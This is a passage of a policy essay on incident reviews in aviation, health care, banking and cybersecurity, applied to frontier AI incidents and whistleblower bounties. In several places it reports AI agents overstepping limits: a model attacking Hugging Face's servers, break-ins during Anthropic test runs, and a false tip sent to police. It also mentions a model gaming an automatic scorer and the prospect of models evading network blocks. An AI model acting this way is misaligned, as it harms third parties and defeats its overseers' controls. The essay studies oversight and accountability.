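The broader recommendations have done worse. The investigation produced 50 in total, AVweb reports, and 33 of the board's recommendations after the crash went to the FAA. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the board rated the FAA's responses to 11 of those 33 unacceptable in September 2026. The board gives a response that rating if the agency disagrees, offers an alternative that wouldn't solve the problem, or takes too long. The other 22 recommendations may also be unfinished, because the FAA can have an acceptable plan that it hasn't yet carried out.

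The best-known dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft and can sound an alert. It could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the board has recommended it since 2008. The FAA's administrator said in July that his agency could go ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from it. The House and Senate had each passed a bill, but neither had become law when their negotiators announced an agreement in November, 18 years after the board's first recommendation. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they were still negotiating the provisions on military aircraft.

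The review of a smaller accident went better. In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail controls to unscrew in flight. The manufacturer changed its manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair or take apart that assembly, instead of judging whether the old one is still good. The board closed the recommendation in April 2026, three years and seven months after the crash.

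Flying has become far safer since Congress created the NTSB in 1967, and accident investigations probably contributed. But engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same period, and the Otter's manufacturer might have changed its manual without being told to. The board hasn't tried very hard to separate these effects. According to an archived page from 2008, it did not conduct formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, acknowledged in the 2025 report that the board's full impact can be difficult to quantify because success means accidents that don't happen.

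A good investigation also prevents nothing if nobody acts on its findings. After a very similar near miss near the same airport in 2013, the FAA failed to move the helicopter route. In 2023 it turned down a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic there. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, the board found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk".

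### Health care

American hospitals have had compulsory root-cause analysis for more than 30 years. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 health-care organisations and programmes, has required it after serious incidents since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*.

Researchers often grade the resulting corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Suppose a nurse picks up the wrong vial and gives a patient a dangerous dose of potassium. Retraining the ward's nurses would be a weak action, because a tired nurse can still make the same mistake. Requiring a second nurse to check each dose would be stronger. Removing concentrated potassium from the ward would be stronger still, because nurses could no longer pick it up by mistake.

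Most hospital reviews produce weak recommendations. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a scoping review of research on hospital investigations, concludes that recommendations mostly try to improve individuals' skills and knowledge instead of the systems they work in. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) graded the recommendations from two years of serious incidents at 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong and rated most of them weak. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* describes a study by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that analyses at one institution most often led to training and reminders about existing policy. Several types of event happened again there despite repeated analyses.

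One likely reason is that a review team can organise a training session quickly, while changing equipment or staffing needs money and someone else's approval.

Counting corrective actions doesn't help much in judging whether patients are safer. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) examined a year's work by 20 committees at a French university hospital. The committees reviewed 1,707 adverse events, analysed 91 of them (about 5 percent) in depth and decided on 206 corrective actions. Perhaps they chose the right events to analyse, but these totals can't show how many patients avoided harm.

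Better data would be hard to get. Hospitals learn about many errors from staff reports, so a review that encourages staff to be open can raise the number of recorded errors while care improves. The most serious errors are also rare in any one hospital, so a year without one may be luck. *Exploring the “Black Box”* found no agreement on how to judge whether a recommendation is effective.

Hospitals have performed many root-cause analyses without finding out whether they work, and have usually followed them with the kind of action least likely to last. The evidence therefore doesn't show that root-cause analysis fails.

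### Banking

American law requires a review when a bank failure costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must explain why the loss happened, assess the agency's supervision and recommend how to prevent another such loss, normally within six months. Inspectors general work inside their agencies but have considerable independence. The review covers the regulator as well as the company, which hardly any of the AI proposals would do.

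Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for the insurance to cover in full. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $16 billion. The Federal Reserve had supervised the bank, so the Fed's inspector general published the review that September. The inspector general blamed the bank's managers for failing to control the risks of very fast growth, but also found that supervisors had not adapted as the bank grew larger and more complex, and should have looked harder at its investments and uninsured deposits.

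Supervisors had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, but nobody made the bank fix them. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

The same inspector general's office had already drawn that lesson from dozens of financial-crisis failures in *Summary Analysis of Failed Bank Reviews* (2011). It found fast growth, risky concentrations, and supervisors who identified weaknesses but should often have acted earlier or more forcefully. The risky assets then were mainly property loans rather than long-term bonds, but supervisors made much the same mistake 12 years later.

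US bank failures fell from 157 in 2010 to none in 2018, but mostly because the crisis had ended and the economy had recovered, so the decline can't show whether these reviews work. A fairer test would compare supervisors who had received a critical review with similar ones who hadn't, but there are few supervisors and they all read the same reports.

The reviews are also slow compared with a bank run. First Republic Bank, which had similar problems with rising interest rates and uninsured deposits, failed on 1 May 2023, nearly five months before the inspector general reported on Silicon Valley Bank.

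### Cybersecurity

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 in an attempt to copy the NTSB for computer security. Its members were officials and industry experts who served part-time. It could not demand evidence, and no law obliged it to review any particular incident. Under the order, its first review was supposed to cover the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had got into several federal agencies, but the board started with a flaw in the widely used software Log4j.

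The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, is about a breach at Microsoft. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board concluded that the hack was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

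Microsoft published a probable explanation in September 2023 and told the review board in November that it was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The correction is a modest but clear achievement of the review.

Microsoft accepted the criticism, expanded a security programme it had already started and tied part of its top executives' pay to security. A year later, Chinese hackers exploited flaws in another Microsoft product, SharePoint, to break into hundreds of organisations. That doesn't prove the reforms failed, because SharePoint is different software with different weaknesses, and there might have been more attacks without the reforms. But outsiders had no good way to find out whether the reforms had worked, because the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed the board's members in January 2025, in the middle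 of their investigation into Chinese hacks of American phone companies.

The strongest causal evidence in this field is about reporting, not reviews. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Kesari of state data breach laws, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent. In states that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent where states closed that loophole. Kesari could measure these effects because state laws differ and identity theft is common, conditions that do not hold for AI disasters.

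### Why better teams may not mean fewer disasters

Advocates of reviews can also point to experiments on debriefs, in which a team discusses what it has just done and how to do it better. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* and found an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations, which would put a typical debriefed team ahead of about 75 percent of teams that had no debrief. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies of after-action reviews and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, which would raise that figure to about 79 percent.

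These effects are large, and a company that skips debriefs is probably missing an easy improvement. But the studies mostly measured performance or learning in training and similar settings, where the same people tried a task, discussed it and usually tried something similar soon afterwards. They quickly found out whether their new approach worked. After a disaster, people get no such practice, and those who could prevent the next one may not have taken part in the review.

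Before the Washington collision, controllers and helicopter crews could have debriefed after every shift and become much better at spotting nearby aircraft, but only the FAA could move a route that left 75 feet between helicopters and planes. A debrief at an AI company might similarly help on-call staff read alerts faster, but they might not have the authority to cancel an expensive training run.

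### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked at how nine American industries collect incident reports to find out what lets an industry learn from them. The industries were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care.

Research has found that few systems manage to both teach safety lessons and punish whoever was responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. Aviation separates the two. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the main voluntary reporting system and removes names from the reports. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

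American railways copied this system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim consider it important that the FAA involved the aviation industry early in the design. They doubt that AI developers would join as readily as airlines did, because the developers compete fiercely and guard technical information.

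Near misses are worth collecting because they far outnumber disasters, so an organisation that reviews only disasters ignores most of its evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

But the definition of an incident has to be clear. When American rules on car defects were vague, manufacturers denied that faults were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for a fault it had disputed. It is also hard to combine information when too many agencies collect it, as in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements.

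Reports make people safer only if somebody investigates them, finds patterns, makes changes and monitors the results. According to Wei and Heim, this cycle isn't mature in AI, where researchers haven't yet agreed on how to classify or investigate incidents.

This study is more useful as a source of designs than as evidence that they work. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with robust reporting systems, so they could not compare those industries with ones that had none. They also didn't weigh the systems' costs against their benefits.

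### What the successful reviews had in common

The recommendations below differ a good deal in what they required and from whom:

| Recommendation | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a new lock ring whenever mechanics repair the seaplane's tail controls | Manufacturer | Manual changed; closed in under four years |
| Keep helicopters away from planes landing in Washington | FAA and transportation secretary | Immediate action, some of it later made permanent |
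| Require ADS-B In | FAA or Congress | Not law 18 years after the first recommendation |
| Fix weak bank supervision | Federal Reserve | Similar weaknesses in 2011 and 2023 |
| Overhaul security culture | Microsoft | Company made changes, but the board that reviewed it no longer exists |

The successful recommendations were for specific physical or procedural changes that the recipient could make without waiting for anyone else. An inspector can check whether such a change has happened by looking in the manual or at a map of helicopter routes. It is much harder to check whether a company's culture has improved or a supervisor has become more forceful.

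Even specific recommendations can fail. The ADS-B In recommendation is specific, but it would impose costs on many aircraft owners, and the FAA did not adopt it. The NTSB couldn't overrule the FAA, but it could keep asking, publish each unsatisfactory answer and take the matter to Congress. It is still doing so after 18 years, whereas the Cyber Safety Review Board, launched in 2022, lasted less than three. The AI investigation boards proposed in Congress couldn't regulate either, so they would depend on similar persistence. Creating them by law would help, because a president could more easily end a board created by executive order.

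This pattern could be partly misleading. Cheap, specific changes are easier to adopt whether or not they prevent much, so a board could raise its adoption rate by recommending only small changes. The hazard on the helicopter route was also much the same in 2013 as in 2025, but the FAA separated the traffic only after 67 people had died. Public attention may have mattered as much as the quality of the investigation.

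### Reviewing models that will soon be replaced

The NTSB usually needs several years to close a recommendation. That can still be worthwhile in aviation because aircraft last so long. De Havilland stopped building the Otter in 1967, but a 2026 change to its manual still protects people who fly in one. A frontier model may be out of use before a review of it is finished. OpenAI had already shut down the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when outside researchers came to study it.

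Some findings from such a review would become outdated quickly. Even if investigators established why that model focused so heavily on the automatic scorer, its successor might be trained differently and have a different weakness. Findings about the company should stay relevant longer, because on-call staff who let a test continue after an alert in June could make the same decision about any model. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts should remain useful when the model changes.

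The hospital distinction between weak and strong actions also seems to apply to AI companies. Telling a model not to submit forms on live websites is a weak action, like retraining a nurse, because it relies on the model to follow the instruction every time. Blocking the submissions at the network is a strong action because it works even if the model ignores the instruction. But a more capable model might find a way around a block that stopped the previous one, a problem hospitals don't have with a lock ring. A company would have to test its strong actions again with each major new model, so a single check by a reviewer would not be enough.

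Reviewers can't wait for a complete explanation before recommending urgent fixes. The NTSB made its urgent recommendations 37 days after the Washington collision and finished its investigation about a year after the collision. An AI review could similarly begin with immediate orders to close an open internet connection or stop a type of test, and report later on the managers' decisions.

Unlike airlines and hospitals, AI companies can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times in a test. Anthropic found three separate break-ins in a search of its 141,006 test runs. If nothing had changed, another 141,006 similar runs would contain three incidents on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent. A clean second search would therefore be fairly good evidence that the company's fixes had worked, at least against that kind of break-in.

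The evidence would be weaker if the new tests were easier or the models had learned to recognise them as tests. Still, few hospitals could measure a corrective action that well, and a law on AI reviews could require companies to measure theirs this way.

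## Can a review stay candid when its findings can lead to fines, lawsuits or bounties?

A review can stay fairly candid if the law protects what people tell the investigators but leaves the underlying facts open to everyone else. American aviation has worked roughly this way for decades. Each kind of protection has a downside, though, usually for victims or regulators.

Suppose an on-call engineer tells a review team that he saw an alert in June and let the test continue because his manager was worried about the schedule. This may be the most useful thing anyone tells the reviewers. It also shows when the company knew about the problem and why it carried on. Hoefer notes that such details could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A colleague who heard the engineer could also report him in the hope of an award. If he expects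 any of this, he may say he doesn't remember clearly what happened in June.

Fear of liability seems to discourage people from reporting incidents. Wei and Heim write that individuals and companies commonly give it as a main reason for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law stopped plaintiffs from demanding their reports as evidence. The physicians were predicting their own behaviour, so the real effect could be smaller.

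### Keeping accident reports out of court

The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, plaintiffs wanted to use the board's report to support claims that included punitive damages. *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991) records that United and General Electric asked the court to exclude the entire report.

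Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers facts in a report, such as wreckage measurements. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* says courts can admit the factual portions at most. A federal court in Washington State was stricter, striking a report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

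Victims therefore lose the most thorough account of the crash and have to pay their own experts to reconstruct it. They also start later than the manufacturers. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, complains that manufacturers get access to the investigation and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely see the evidence until the board has finished. An AI board that relied on developers' expertise in the same way would have given OpenAI a similar head start over Hugging Face.

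The rule appears to cover only suits for damages. An AI law that copied its wording would give the on-call engineer less reason to fear plaintiffs, but a regulator could probably still use a review to seek a fine, and a whistleblower could still earn a share of it.

### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

To address fear of the regulator, aviation has a third party, NASA, receive voluntary reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Under an older version of the guidance, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, the FAA can't use these reports, or information derived from them, in disciplinary action, except in cases of crimes and accidents.

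The scheme can also spare a pilot the penalty if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. NASA's conditions are that the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, according to Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

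In an AI version, the 10-day deadline would have to run from discovery of the incident, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police.

A ban on using derived information could also interfere with bounties. Suppose an engineer's confidential report leads a regulator to an incriminating memo, and a colleague later sends in the same memo. The regulator might have to prove that it could have found the memo through the colleague alone. If it can't, there may be no fine and no award.

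European aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Names are removed from reports, and under a "just culture" people aren't punished for honest mistakes but still answer for gross negligence and deliberate violations. This is good evidence that the law can compel people to report without punishing them for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act.

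Removing names would protect AI staff less well, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed report could identify the company and perhaps the team. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with broad categories in standard reports, but a root-cause analysis without a narrative wouldn't explain much. The paper also suggests varying the detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the incident, or for a court, which is more promising for reviews.

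### Reviews that stay secret

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a legal privilege for safety work in health care. A hospital can prepare an analysis of an error for a specialised safety organisation, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain it. The patient's medical record remains available, so a family can prove that a nurse gave the wrong dose but may never read the hospital's discussion of why. The privilege also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the analysis, which matters because many hospital reviews end in weak recommendations.

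A company can get much of the same secrecy by having lawyers run the review. Confidential conversations between a company's lawyers and its staff are usually privileged if their purpose is legal advice, although the facts discussed are not. The privilege protects the company much better than the employees interviewed, because the company decides whether to give it up. It can publish the conclusions and keep the interviews secret, or hand an employee's interview to prosecutors against her wishes.

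Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that some firms deliberately keep fewer records of incidents because plaintiffs might later use them in lawsuits. Reviewers then can't give a candid account of a decision if it was never documented and the people involved won't admit to remembering it.

SB 53's exemption from public-records requests gives companies much less secrecy, because a plaintiff could still ask a court to make the company hand over its own copy of an incident report.

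### Who can collect an award for what a review finds

If investigators could collect awards for what they heard in interviews, employees would have every reason to avoid them. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, the SEC rule that defines original information, therefore generally excludes what the following people learn through their work:

- officers and directors who hear about alleged misconduct from someone else or through the company's procedures for dealing with it;
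- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, and outside firms that do this work;
- staff of firms hired to investigate possible violations of law;
- outside accountants, for much of what they learn about a client during work that the securities laws require.

They can't avoid the restriction by giving the information to a friend, because the SEC generally excludes it for the friend too.

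The rule has three exceptions. An auditor can qualify for an award if she reasonably believes that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. She can also qualify once 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor, the audit committee, or the company's chief legal or compliance officer. If they already knew, the 120 days start on the day she found out. None of these exceptions covers privileged conversations with lawyers.

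How this would apply to AI safety staff is unclear. An evaluator who checks whether each model meets the company's published safety framework might count as compliance staff, since SB 53 makes the framework binding, but one who looks for new dangerous capabilities probably wouldn't.

### The engineer whose warning disappeared

On 10 May an engineer in California emails her manager that agents in a test can reach the internet. In July the agents break into another company's servers. The AI company hires a law firm to investigate, and in August the lawyers interview her about the email. On 15 October the company publishes a report that omits her warning, and tells investors that managers first learned of the problem in July.

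She can report the email because she wrote it. She can also compare it with the published report and explain why the report is misleading. She should leave out what the lawyers told her in the interview, since that is probably privileged. If a friend in the compliance department shows her an unpublished draft, the SEC probably won't count the draft either, unless it shows wrongdoing by the friend.

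On 20 October the engineer tells the chief legal officer that the report is false. If she files the same information with the SEC by 17 February, 120 days later, the SEC treats it as having arrived on 20 October. If an internal auditor independently finds the email and also tells the chief legal officer on 20 October, his information cannot qualify until 17 February unless another exception applies. Read literally, the rules let him keep the October date only if he files on 17 February itself.

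An employee's interview with the company's lawyers doesn't make her later tip involuntary, because the lawyers don't work for the government. But if a federal investigation board interviews her about the same subject before she submits the tip, she could well lose the award. A mandatory review could therefore unintentionally disqualify whistleblowers from bounties.

Her options look like this:

| Whom she tells | What would make it a violation | Protection from retaliation | Possible reward |
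|---|---|---|---|
| Chief legal officer | The company broke the law | Yes, under California law | None |
| SEC | The false account misled investors | Yes | 10 to 30 percent of sanctions above $1 million |
| A federal court, under the False Claims Act | The company used the false account to obtain government money | Yes | 15 to 30 percent of the recovery |
| California's attorney general | The report broke SB 53 or the company's own framework | Yes | None |
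| European AI Office | The review fell short of the company's EU duties | Doubtful | None |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | No authority would decide | Generally not | None |

The same email could earn an employee up to $6 million if the SEC collected $20 million, or nothing if California fined the company $1 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that California would protect her report of a breach whatever her job. Counsel Stack's text of the law shows that her report is also exempt from public-records requests if her job is to assess or manage risk.

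If the report had only left out her warning, without making a false claim about July, she might have no violation to report, because American law doesn't generally require a company to publish a complete review.

### How each could check the other

A mandatory review could help with one of the main weaknesses of bounties, which is that many AI dangers break no law. If the law required an honest review after every serious incident, hiding the engineer's email from the reviewers would be an offence, even if running the test had been legal. A regulator could fine the company for hiding the email and pay the engineer a share.

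But she shouldn't need a bounty to correct a simple mistake. The law could let everyone interviewed read how the draft uses their evidence and send a protected objection to the authority. The company could then add the email before publication. If it refused without a good reason, the authority would know which omission to investigate.

Reviews could also test whistleblowers' claims. A small bounty office might struggle to judge whether agents could reach the internet in May, but a review team with the network logs could find out. If the engineer were wrong, the review would protect her manager from a false accusation. Under the SEC rules in the Federal Register's *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2011), a whistleblower already has some reason to want a thorough review, because she gets credit for the findings her employer passes on to the SEC.

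The reviewers and the enforcement staff would need to work separately. Reviewers could tell enforcement staff which logs and emails exist but keep the interviews to themselves, so enforcement staff would have to gather their own testimony. This would take time and money, and some enforcement cases would fail. But the other industries' experience suggests that few systems combine review and enforcement successfully. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing.

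### What a company should get for owning up

According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators for good faith, if they disclose near misses.

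Early reports and candid reports can require different protection. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know immediately. OpenAI currently waits until it is confident an incident has occurred, and he didn't commit to a deadline. A company has good reason to wait if it expects lawyers to exploit every error in its first notice. A law could excuse honest errors in that notice if the company corrects them promptly, without excusing the incident itself.

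Critics can reasonably object that immunity lets companies escape blame, since a developer could report each failure, collect its credit and carry on as before. Aviation is also a weaker precedent for corporate immunity than it appears, because its penalty waiver protects individual pilots who made honest mistakes. Giving the same protection to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be a much bigger concession. Copying the five-year condition wouldn't work well either, because a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests might soon commit a violation, and for the next five years reporting would earn it no immunity.

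The objection is strongest when somebody has been harmed, because immunity takes compensation away from victims, and weaker for near misses, which have no victims. A sensible compromise would protect individuals' statements in every review, give companies some credit for reporting near misses, and leave victims free to sue over actual harm using evidence from other sources.

Bounties could also reduce the amount of immunity companies need. Suppose disclosing a near miss would cost a company $10 million in fines and lost business, and there is a 10 percent chance that it would come out anyway. Hiding it costs $1 million on average, so the company hides it. To deter this by punishment alone, the extra fine for concealment would have to exceed $90 million. If bounties raised the chance of exposure to 50 percent, an extra fine of just over $10 million would be enough. If regulators also reduced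 the cost of voluntary disclosure to $4 million, the company would save money by reporting the near miss even without an extra fine, because hiding it would cost $5 million on average.
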